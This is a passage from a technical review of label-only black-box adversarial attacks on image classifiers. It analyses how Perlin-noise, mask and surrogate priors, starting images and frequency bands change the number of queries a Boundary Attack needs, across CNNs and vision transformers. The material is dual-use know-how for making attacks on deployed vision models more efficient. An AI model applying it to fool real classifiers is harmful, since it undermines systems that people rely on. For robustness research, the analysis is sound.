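On a flat boundary with well-tuned steps, a prior would save the same factor throughout. The step sizes probably account for some of the growth in that factor. All eight variants use the same step sizes, and with these the unbiased walk loses a growing share of its candidates as it approaches the original image. The savings would probably be smaller against an unbiased walk with its own well-chosen steps.

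### How the priors combine

Each prior appears in four pairs of runs that differ only in whether that prior is used. Perlin noise raised the final success rate by 24, 36, 22 and 36 percentage points, an average of 29.5. The mask added 17.5 points on average, and the surrogate added 4.5.

Perlin noise and the mask helped more together than their separate effects suggest. Alone, they added 24 and 11 points to the unbiased walk's 33%. Those gains would add up to 68%, but the walk with both reached 80%. The extra 12 points are about four standard errors, and the four runs with the surrogate show a similar excess of 14 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

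Measured in queries, though, the combined saving at the 33% mark equals the product of the separate savings (2.7 × 1.6 ≈ 4.3). At the lower success rates, the product is within 6% of the combined saving. This is what one would expect if the two priors remove different kinds of waste. Perlin noise avoids patterns that are too fine, the mask avoids places where the images already agree, and a proposal can have either fault without the other.

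The mask reduces queries by a larger factor later in the run, so multiplying fixed factors does not explain all 12 points. Adding the mask to Perlin noise cut the queries needed by a factor of 1.6 at a success rate of 33% and 2.1 at 57%. The unbiased walk never reached 57%, so it is unknown whether the mask alone would have saved as much at that rate.

I suspect it would not, because the mask corrects a specific weakness of Perlin noise. Suppose four neighbouring pixels of the current image are brighter than the original by 10, 30, 10 and 30 levels, a coarse difference with fine stripes on top. A smooth proposal that darkens the area by 2 levels per pixel leaves the stripes as strong as before. With the mask, the proposal subtracts 1, 3, 1 and 3 levels, which weakens both the stripes and the coarse difference. This works only where neighbouring differences have the same sign, since the mask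 ignores signs, but it gives the walk some control over fine detail that Perlin noise alone cannot change.

The mask also changes as the walk proceeds, so the sideways moves are no longer confined to the few hundred dimensions per colour channel that a fixed Perlin grid allows, a limit that pixel noise does not have. Brunner and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it fits the mask's growing value and the goose photograph described earlier, where the mask helped Perlin noise but not pixel noise. One test would be to shift the Perlin grid at random for every proposal, since the mask should then add less.

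### Whether the surrogate helped at all

Adding the surrogate to the other two priors lowered the success rate from 72% to 69% at 10,000 queries but raised it from 80% to 85% at 15,000.

The two runs used the same images, so the standard error of the 3-point drop at 10,000 queries depends on how many images changed their outcome. If the runs had used different images, the standard error would be 2 points and the drop would be unremarkable. If the attack succeeded on 65 images only without the surrogate and on 35 only with it, the drop would be three standard errors. If those counts were 215 and 185, it would be 1.5. The paper gives only the totals, which fit both cases.

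The rest of the table suggests that the surrogate helps slightly. From 5,000 queries onwards, it raised the success rate in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and its average effect at the end, 4.5 points, is about four standard errors. (The 12 comparisons are not independent, because each run supplies three of them.) In the strongest attack, the surrogate reduced the median number of queries by only 1%, from 5,485 to 5,432. Brunner and colleagues attribute the small effect to a weak surrogate. Tashiro and colleagues cut the number of queries roughly tenfold with four surrogates, so this result is weak evidence about surrogates in general.

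All eight runs attack one Inception-v3, so none of these error estimates covers a change of network. Testing more images would not show whether Perlin noise reduces the number of queries by the same factor on a different classifier.

### Why savings from different papers cannot be lined up

In the second version of their paper, Brunner and colleagues reported that the Perlin walk succeeded on 40% of the images after 15,000 queries. In the published version, the figure is 57%. By interpolation, the published walk passes 40% after about 7,800 queries, so the changes between the two versions reduced the number of queries needed by a factor of 1.9, more than the mask did. Comparing the older Perlin result with the newer unbiased one would therefore suggest that Perlin noise adds 7 points instead of 24.

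The starting image can matter even more. In *Copy and Paste*, Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019) kept the same network, success threshold, and walk with Perlin noise and the mask, and changed only the starting image. They used a surrogate to find the most important region in several photographs of the target class, such as an animal's face, and smoothed the outline so that the patch would not depend too closely on that surrogate. They made 50 candidates by pasting the patches into the original image at random sizes and positions, then tested them in order of distance until the attacked network gave the target label, which usually happened within the first ten.

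| Starting image | Success after 500 queries | After 5,000 | After 15,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest photograph of the target class | 4% | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Pasted patch | 29% | 75% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patch, retuned attack | 32% | 86% | 96% | 1,028 |

The first row matches the eight-way table in every figure, so it is almost certainly the same run. The new start alone cut the median by a factor of 3.6, so a surrogate was far more useful for choosing the first image than for steering the walk from the usual one. A pasted patch also leaves most pixels identical to the original. The mask is zero at those pixels, so it confines the whole search to the patch. Diehl and colleagues intended this, but they did not run the new start without the mask to see how much the mask contributed.

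Brendel and colleagues, however, call the Boundary Attack "very stable against the choice of the initial point". The two findings are compatible because Brendel and colleagues judged the perturbation left after a very long walk, while Diehl and colleagues counted the queries needed to pass a fairly loose threshold. Shi and colleagues argue in their CAB paper that, for a fixed number of queries, starting with less noise leaves less noise at the end on average. Their proof covers a single step and assumes that images further from the original are more likely to fool the classifier. *CGBA* (2023) reports that an attack which estimates the boundary's direction also improves significantly if it tries just a few photographs of the target class and keeps the one that leads to the nearest boundary point.

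The loose threshold explains part of the effect of pasted patches. Some pasted images were already within 25.89 of the original, including one with a garter snake that needed a single query. Diehl and colleagues object to their own success here because they think an image that visibly contains both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial merely because the classifier names the dog. The stricter limit of Guo and colleagues would be a distance of 16.4 on images of this size. By the 1/D² rule for tuned walks, reaching it takes about 2.5 times as many queries as reaching 25.89.

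The table sets changes of this kind beside the priors. The flat-boundary estimates are mine and much rougher than the rest.

| Change | Factor in queries | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch and retuned attack | 5.3 | ratio of medians |
| Pasted patch alone | 3.6 | ratio of medians |
| *Perlin noise* | 2.7 | interpolation at 33% |
| Threshold of 25.89 instead of 16.4 | 2.5 | flat-boundary estimate |
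| One query per iteration instead of two | 2.0 | counting |
| Published set-up instead of the earlier version | 1.9 | interpolation at 40% |
| Images 224 pixels wide instead of 299 | 1.8 | flat-boundary estimate |
| *Mask* | 1.6 | interpolation at 33% |
| *Surrogate* | 1.2 | interpolation at 33% |

Comparing two attacks within one paper removes some of these differences, but not those that affect the two attacks unequally, such as the extra query per iteration in Guo and colleagues' experiment. The ratio also depends on the success threshold. Even within the eight-way test, the saving from Perlin noise ranges from a factor of 1.9 to 2.7 across thresholds.

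The ranking of whole attacks can also change for the same reasons. The paper that introduced Opt-attack reports that it is more efficient than the Boundary Attack. But when Brunner and colleagues ran its published code on their 1,000 images, it succeeded on 7% within 15,000 queries, compared with 33% for the unbiased Boundary Attack. The unbiased attack did better in their tests than in earlier studies, and they suspected that their starting images or settings were the reason. A label-only attack that estimates gradients from many queries did worst, with no run succeeding before 276,000 queries and a median of 2.48 million.

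### What other groups found

No one appears to have published a repeat of the full eight-way design. Liu, Sun and Li (2020), in *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks Using Biased Sampling*, come closest to independently testing the two stronger priors. They replaced the unbiased sampling in existing label-only attacks with low-frequency noise and a regional mask, and report that this made the attacks more efficient on ImageNet.

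The transformer study by Shi and colleagues allows a more exact comparison because the plain Boundary Attack and the surrogate-free biased version start from the same images with the same initial steps (δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.003). In 25 untargeted comparisons across three data sets, the biased attack's median distance was 29 to 66% smaller, typically 45%. By the 1/D² rule, the plain attack would need at least 3.3 times as many queries to close a 45% gap. This is in the same range as the eight-way savings, although the goal, the starting images and most of the networks differ.

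The benefit of biased sampling again depends heavily on the starting image. In the CAB experiments, where the walk began from a surrogate's adversarial image instead of random noise, the biased attack ended only 2 to 11% closer to the original image than the plain attack, even with a surrogate gradient.

The only targeted comparison by Shi and colleagues contradicts the targeted result from Brunner and colleagues, where the same prior appeared to save queries. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, the biased walk ended further from the original image than the plain walk did. By the 1/D² rule, it would have needed about 1.8 times as many queries to get as close.

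Several differences could be responsible. Shi and colleagues started from a random photograph of the target class, while Brunner and colleagues searched for the closest one. A more distant photograph leaves more fine detail for smooth proposals to remove. The mask helps with removing it, but Shi and colleagues may have run the biased attack without the mask, since they describe the attack only as concentrating on low frequencies. They also attacked a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, used a longer sideways step, and rounded every image before the query.

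The two studies also measure progress differently. After 1,000 queries in the eight-way test, the walk with Perlin noise and the mask had succeeded on 9% of the images and the unbiased walk on 3%. These early successes come mostly from images that were easy or had a close starting photograph, and we can't infer the median distance on the other 91% from them. Perlin noise reduced the median distance after 1,000 queries in the 2018 challenge, but on 64-by-64-pixel images. Rerunning the targeted test on the hybrid network, starting from the closest photograph, with and without the mask, would show whether the network or the set-up reversed the result.

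## What the savings say about where adversarial directions lie

In the eight-way test, smooth proposals saved more queries than the mask or the surrogate, which suggests that adversarial perturbations are in some sense low-frequency. That could mean any of three things:

- Density: a random coarse pattern is more likely than pixel noise of the same length to push an image across the boundary.
- Size: the smallest perturbation that changes the label is a coarse one.
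- Dimension: coarse patterns help only because there are fewer of them, so any equally small search space would do as well.

The evidence supports the claim about density for ordinary ImageNet classifiers but contradicts the other two. The density claim is also doubtful on some other data sets.

### How much of the normal a query saving implies

Query savings are evidence only about the density of adversarial directions in a band, and a modest effect is enough to explain the published savings. In a tuned walk on a flat boundary, a prior divides the number of queries by G². For the coarsest eighth of the cosine frequencies along each axis (r = 1/8), G² equals 64ρ², where ρ² is the band's share of the normal's squared length. Guo and colleagues needed 1.8 to 2.4 times fewer iterations with coarse noise, which requires a ρ² of only 3 to 4% if r = 1/8 was typical of their runs. Perlin noise puts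 nearly all its energy in the same band, and its 2.7-fold saving requires a ρ² of about 4%.

The band contains 1.6% of the dimensions, so these shares mean that it holds two or three times as much of the normal's squared length per dimension as the average. The other 96% would lie in the finer waves. The band's true share could be much larger, because the walk loses part of any gain while it removes fine detail from the starting image. An attack that computes gradients doesn't have this problem, so it gives a better estimate.

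### A gradient attack confined to coarse waves

The Carlini-Wagner attack uses gradients to search for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label. Guo and colleagues restricted it to coarse waves by applying the DCT to each gradient and dropping the coefficients outside the band. The table gives their results on ResNet-50, with the ℓ2 distance corresponding to each average MSE.

| Frequency ratio r | Dimensions | Success rate | Average MSE, in millionths | ℓ2 distance |
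|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 100% | 27.8 | 2.0 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 69.4 | 3.2 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 161 | 4.9 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56% | 156 | 4.8 |

At r = 1/8 the MSE was 2.5 times as large as in the full space, so the smallest perturbations also use fine waves. Guo and colleagues call the coarse perturbations near-optimal, which is reasonable for their purposes. They count a label-only attack as successful at an MSE of 0.001, 14 times the average in the table, so the restriction should seldom prevent a success. On a flat boundary, a random subspace of the same size would multiply the MSE by 64 and put the average above that limit.

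The same ratio gives an estimate of ρ², because on a flat boundary the restriction multiplies the smallest distance by 1/ρ and the MSE by 1/ρ². A ratio of 2.5 means ρ² is about 0.40. The coarsest 1/64 of the dimensions would then hold roughly 40% of the normal's squared length, and the sampling gain would be √(0.40 × 64), or about 5.

This is a rough inference that Guo and colleagues do not make. It divides one average by another instead of comparing the two perturbations image by image, and it assumes that the attack found the true minimum in both spaces. It also concerns only normals close to the original image, while the walk makes most of its queries further away.

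The narrower bands show how rough the estimate is. Every pattern available at r = 1/32 is also available at r = 1/16, so the smallest perturbation cannot shrink when the band narrows. The average MSE still falls slightly, presumably because it covers only the images on which the attack succeeded. At r = 1/16 the estimate gives a ρ² of 17% and a gain of 6.7, although the random-noise test found the best ratio near 1/8. The 4.5% of images missing from the average could account for this, but only if the attack needed an MSE of about 0.003 on them, 17 times that on the others.

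QEBA found only a quarter of the normal's squared length in a subspace with four times as many dimensions, so this share probably also varies with the network and the distance from the original image. A gain of 5 would cut the number of queries a tuned walk needs by a factor of about 26, far more than anyone has measured with smooth proposals alone.

### Low, middle, high and random sets of equal size

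Testing whether any smaller search space would help as much requires comparing spaces with the same number of dimensions. The gain of a subspace is ρ√(d/k), so when k is fixed, the subspace with the larger ρ has a larger gain and a smaller minimum perturbation. Ranking these subspaces by the minimum perturbation that a gradient attack finds in each therefore also ranks them for a random search, at least on a flat boundary.

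*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* describes such a comparison. Sharma and colleagues divided the cosine waves of a 299 by 299 image into four overlapping sets of n² waves per colour channel, with n at 256, 128, 64 or 32. The table shows the sets for n = 128, each of which keeps 18.3% of the waves. (The cut-offs and widths follow from the construction in their appendix.)

| Set | Waves it keeps | Half-wave along the finer axis |
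|---|---|---|
| Low | both indices below 128 | 2.3 pixels or wider |
| Middle | larger index from about 191 to 230 | 1.3 to 1.6 pixels |
| High | larger index above about 270 | 1.0 to 1.1 pixels |
| Random | about 29 random rows and 29 random columns of coefficients | any width |

Sharma and colleagues then ran the momentum iterative method, the gradient attack that had won the 2017 competition, on 1,000 images. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 brightness levels in untargeted attacks and up to 32 in targeted ones. They generated some perturbations using the attacked network itself and others using different networks. They also put image-cleaning steps from the competition's four best defences in front of an adversarially trained network, and attacked it with perturbations they had made without those steps.

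The low set did better than the middle, high and random sets in all of these settings, so the retained waves have to be coarse, and using fewer dimensions is not enough. The random set is the most direct control because every wave is equally likely to be in it, which makes the expected gain 1. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking and re-enlarging it, gave much the same results as the low set.

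The comparison shows less clearly where the coarse advantage ends. Most cosine waves are very fine, so the middle set is in the middle only by rank, and even its coarsest waves have half-waves only 1.6 pixels wide along one axis. For n = 32, the low set stops at half-waves about 9 pixels wide and the middle set starts at 1.4, so only the random set covers the waves in between. The experiment also limits the largest change to any pixel value instead of the ℓ2 distance, so its success rates can't be converted into values of ρ².

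### Why coarse waves help a random search but not a gradient attack

On an undefended NasNet, the attack confined to the low set succeeded less often than the unrestricted attack. Coarse perturbations also transferred between undefended networks no better than unrestricted ones. Yet coarse noise speeds up the random walk on an undefended ResNet-50.

These results are compatible because an attacker with gradients doesn't have to search for the normal. One gradient computation gives the whole normal, however many dimensions the image has, so restricting the attack only discards part of it. A random walk has to find the normal by chance, which takes a number of queries proportional to d/G². Restricting the walk discards the same part of the normal, but the queries it saves may far outweigh that loss.

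The table gives this calculation for a flat boundary, using the rough estimate of 40%. The last two columns are relative to a search among all waves, and the last one applies while the walk's perturbation is still far above its minimum.

| Search space | Share of dimensions | Share of normal's squared length | Smallest perturbation | Queries of a tuned walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All waves | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
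| Coarsest eighth along each axis | 1.6% | 40% | 1.6 | 0.04 |
| All other waves | 98.4% | 60% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Random subspace | 1.6% | 1.6% | 8 | 1 |

An attacker with gradients who had to choose between coarse and fine waves would keep the fine ones, because they contain the smaller adversarial perturbation. A random walker would keep the coarse ones, because they hold about 42 times as much of the normal's squared length per dimension. The fine waves hold more in total because they have 63 times as many dimensions.

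This distinction explains much of an apparent conflict in the literature. An unrestricted perturbation can have most of its energy in high frequencies even if each low-frequency wave matters far more than each high-frequency one. Evidence that networks are more vulnerable to high frequencies therefore need not contradict the success of low-frequency attacks, although *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) describes the two as contradictory.

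The flat-boundary account does not explain one of Sharma and colleagues' results. On the adversarially trained network, restricting perturbations to coarse waves raised the success rate of one-step untargeted attacks and ten-step targeted attacks, both of which used the network's own gradients. If the boundary were flat, discarding part of the gradient could never help. Over steps of that length, the full gradient must therefore have been a worse guide than its coarse part. The advantage disappeared when the untargeted attack took ten steps and could correct its course.

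### Sensitivity to single waves

A more direct way to measure density is to add one wave at a time and count the errors. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, using Fourier waves, which are closely related to the cosine waves in the DCT. They gave every wave the same ℓ2 length, added it to the test images with a random sign, and plotted the error rate for each combination of horizontal and vertical frequency as a heat map. On a flat boundary, a wave of fixed length changes the label when its component along the normal is large enough, so the heat map roughly shows density.

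In the ImageNet map, an ordinary ResNet-50 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The map covers only the lowest 63 by 63 frequencies, so much of the sensitive area is still fairly coarse, and the result is not clear evidence against coarse priors. On an image 224 pixels wide, the map ends at half-waves of 3.6 pixels, while the band at r = 1/8 ends at 8 pixels. At some frequencies with a wavelength of 15.7 pixels, accuracy fell below 30%, compared with 76% on clean images.

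Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, made similar maps for four ImageNet networks: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet. The networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones. Tsuzuku and Sato then added the same wave to every image, using the frequency that worked best on average. With changes of at most 10 brightness levels, this wave altered 35 to 50% of the predictions, depending on the network, whereas random noise with the same limit altered 8 to 12%.

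Both pairs of results suggest that the very lowest frequencies are not the best. Including them in a prior does little harm, because there are so few. At r = 1/8 on a 224-pixel image, the coarsest quarter of the band along each axis contains only 49 of its 784 waves per colour channel. If the normal had no component along them, leaving them out would save about 6% of the queries. This may be one reason cosine sampling did no better or worse than Perlin noise, in which the coarsest waves are weak.

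Tsuzuku and Sato also explain why single waves affect these networks so strongly. A convolution applies the same small filter everywhere in the image. If the filter wraps around at the edges, it can only strengthen, weaken or shift a wave. They prove that in a stack of such layers, without downsampling or non-linear steps, the input directions that change the output most are single Fourier waves. Small filters also respond similarly to neighbouring frequencies, so the waves that affect the network most should cluster, as they do in the maps.

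Real networks have non-linear steps, so the proof is only a guide, but two comparisons support it. Networks built from fully connected layers instead of convolutions mostly lacked the sensitive spots. Changing a single pixel, even by the full brightness range, altered almost no predictions on any network. The theory does not predict which frequencies a trained network will be sensitive to, so one has to look at the training data to find out.

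### Distances to the boundary along cosine waves

Heat maps use fairly large perturbations and the same fixed pattern for every image. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead measured how far each image is from the boundary in different parts of the spectrum. They divided the DCT waves into small blocks of equal size, from coarsest to finest. For each image and block, they used DeepFool to find the smallest perturbation made only of that block's waves that would change the label to a wrong one.

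On ResNet-50, the distances were small in the coarse blocks and large in the fine ones. VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 gave similar curves. The number of dimensions cannot explain the difference because the blocks are equal in size, and chance in a random search cannot explain it because DeepFool follows gradients. Blocks from a randomly rotated basis showed no such differences. This measurement supports the density claim more directly than the others, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues cite it as the reason low-frequency attacks need fewer queries.

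They also tested whether the pattern comes from the architecture or from the data. They took the DCT of every ImageNet image, swapped its low and high frequencies, transformed it back, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. People could hardly recognise them, but the network reached 68% accuracy, compared with 76% for the ordinary network on ordinary images. Its boundary was now closest in the fine blocks, though the curve was not an exact mirror image of the original. The same architecture can therefore be most sensitive to either low or high frequencies, depending on which frequencies carry the information in its training images.

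Against the network trained on swapped images, a label-only attack should therefore need more queries with coarse proposals and fewer with proposals from the finest waves. Running such an attack could test this prediction.

### What natural images contribute

Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, but that alone does not make a classifier sensitive to those frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that a network forms boundaries only along features that help it tell the training classes apart. When they removed the high frequencies from the 32 by 32 pixel photographs of CIFAR-10 and trained a network on the result, its boundary moved far from the images in the high-frequency directions. Its accuracy on the original images was about 90%, compared with 93% for a network trained on the originals. The network trained on the originals classified only 27% of the filtered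 images correctly, because it had learned to rely on the fine detail that filtering removed.

Later training could even move the boundary. A network that was sensitive to fine waves lost that sensitivity after a few more rounds of training on filtered images. In a related experiment, the sensitivity returned when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues put the fine-detail images back into the training set.

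ImageNet classifiers can also use fine detail. Yin and colleagues removed the coarse waves from images and trained networks on what was left, which was nearly invisible to people. The networks still reached 50% accuracy. Accuracy fell much faster when they removed coarse waves than when they removed fine ones, and they suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine waves more easily because fine waves carry so little of the energy in natural images.

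A similar argument may explain why classifiers are also fairly robust to changes at the very lowest frequencies. Overall brightness and slow shading vary a great deal between photographs of the same object, so a useful classifier has to tolerate large changes in them. Somewhat higher frequencies still describe shapes and parts but vary less. The published measurements are consistent with this account but do not test it.

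### Where the pattern depends on the data set

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that whether adversarial examples are high-frequency or low-frequency depends on the data set. They computed how strongly each frequency in an adversarial perturbation affected a network's output and averaged the results over the validation images. For ordinary networks, the frequencies with the strongest effect were high on CIFAR-10 and low to middle on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet. Attacks restricted to a single frequency showed the same difference between data sets.

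They also trained networks on images with some frequency coefficients removed. Removing 90% of the coefficients in the lowest quarter of the spectrum reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on Tiny ImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, removing nearly all of the coefficients in the highest quarter made almost no difference.

Maiya and colleagues define low frequency much more broadly than Guo and colleagues do. They number the frequencies by the 64 waves of an 8 by 8 pixel block and call the first half low. If they apply the transform block by block, as JPEG does, nearly all of the r = 1/8 band falls into the first one or two frequencies along each axis. Their results therefore support coarse sampling on ImageNet in general but provide little evidence about the best cut-off.

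Other studies also found that CIFAR-10 differs from ImageNet, but they disagree on how. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found fairly uniform distances across the CIFAR-10 spectrum. According to *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while those trained on Tiny ImageNet are sensitive mainly to low ones. If the normal were spread evenly over the spectrum, every band would have a gain of 1 and coarse proposals would save no queries. If the normal had larger components along fine waves, coarse proposals would require more queries.

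Sharma and colleagues think this happens because CIFAR-10 images, at 32 by 32 pixels, leave too little room for a varied spectrum. But Maiya and colleagues shrank ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet images before training and still found the pattern of the larger images, which suggests that the cause is the content of the data set rather than image size. Size still limits how many queries a prior can save. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so an unbiased walk needs only about a fiftieth as many queries as on a 224-by-224-pixel image, other things being equal.

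Sharma and colleagues also found that removing dimensions only weakened their attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The attack's success rate fell from 54.6% with all 32 frequencies per axis to 46.4% with 16 and 26.5% with four. But this was a gradient attack, which should do worse under any restriction if the boundary is flat, so the result does not show that a random search would also do worse. The network misclassified 12.9% of the images without an attack, so with four frequencies per axis, or 1/64 of the waves, the attack still caused about a third of the extra errors it caused with all of them. Adversarial directions may therefore be quite dense among coarse waves for this network.

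Label-only attacks give only weak evidence about where adversarial directions lie. In the CAB experiments, biased sampling helped the Boundary Attack more on ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which fits the measurements. However, it helped least on MNIST, where Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that classifiers are most sensitive at low frequencies. The starting images also differed between the data sets.

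### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training leaves a network's remaining weaknesses concentrated more in low-frequency directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that it moved the decision boundary further from the images at all frequencies, and most at high ones, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, training with coarse perturbations made the network less sensitive to fine ones, even though the training perturbations had hardly any energy at high frequencies.

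Yin and colleagues reached a similar result with random noise on CIFAR-10. Their adversarially trained network resisted fine noise far better than the ordinary network, but made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary network at the lowest frequencies. Gradient attacks on the ordinary network produced perturbations with energy across the whole spectrum, while those on the adversarially trained network produced mostly coarse perturbations.

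Maiya and colleagues saw adversarial training shift sensitivity from high to low frequencies only on CIFAR-10, so they object to the common description of it as such a shift. ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet classifiers were already most sensitive at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated that sensitivity further while making them more robust at every frequency.

For the random walk, the starting point matters less than the direction of the change. If the boundary moves farther away in the fine directions than in the coarse ones, the coarse band holds a larger share of the boundary's new normal vector, and the gain from biased sampling rises. Smooth proposals should then save a larger fraction of the queries against an adversarially trained network, although the attack as a whole becomes harder. The strong results of Perlin noise in the 2018 challenge are consistent with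 this.

Sharma and colleagues go further and call the defended networks roughly as vulnerable to coarse perturbations as undefended ones. This seems to conflict with the boundary moving away everywhere. Perturbation size may explain the conflict, since Sharma and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels, while Maiya and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks against changes of up to 4. A network can become robust to small coarse perturbations and still fail on large ones. Sharma and colleagues also note that, at the 16-level limit, their coarse perturbations were visible whenever they kept 128 or fewer frequencies per axis.

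### Vision transformers

Most of these measurements come from convolutional networks, and the theory about single waves depends on convolutions. Vision transformers could therefore differ, and several studies suggest that their weaknesses lie at lower frequencies:

- *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) filtered the perturbations of a gradient attack and found that plain transformers resist the high-frequency part better than convolutional networks do. Transformers with added convolutional blocks lost some of this advantage.
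- *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) attacked the phases of an image's Fourier waves, which determine where their peaks fall. The resulting changes were mostly high-frequency for ResNet-50 and mostly low-frequency for the other models in the comparison.
- *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples do the damage in convolutional networks, and the low and middle ones in transformers.

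*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) reports contrary evidence. It used DeepFool to find small perturbations and computed their DCT. The perturbations for a transformer spread over almost the whole spectrum, while those for the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and BiT stayed at low frequencies.

The 2025 result for convolutional networks may be consistent with the older picture, in which adversarial directions are densest among coarse waves. Filtering an adversarial example measures how much harm a whole band does, and the middle and high bands contain most of the waves. The disagreement about transformers is harder to explain this way, because *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* also looked at the energy of whole perturbations and ranked the two kinds of network in the opposite order. The studies used different attacks, and as Yin and colleagues point out, the spectrum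 of a perturbation depends on how the attacker constructs it. Measuring distances in equal-sized DCT blocks on both kinds of network would be a fairer comparison.

In Shi and colleagues' untargeted attacks from random noise, smooth proposals evidently helped on transformers, but no more than on convolutional networks. The biased Boundary Attack ended 45% closer to the original image than the plain one on ResNet-101 and 40% closer on VGG-19, compared with 35% and 45% on two transformers. Smooth proposals should save more queries on transformers if transformers really are weaker at low frequencies, but these results show no sign of a larger saving.

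The finding about added convolutional blocks may be relevant to the one targeted test in which the biased walk did worse than the unbiased one, because the network in that test was a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network. If the hybrid is more sensitive to high-frequency perturbations than a plain transformer, smooth proposals would help less. That could explain a weak benefit but is unlikely to explain a loss, because the biased walk did better in all of Shi and colleagues' untargeted comparisons. The distant starting photographs remain a more likely cause.
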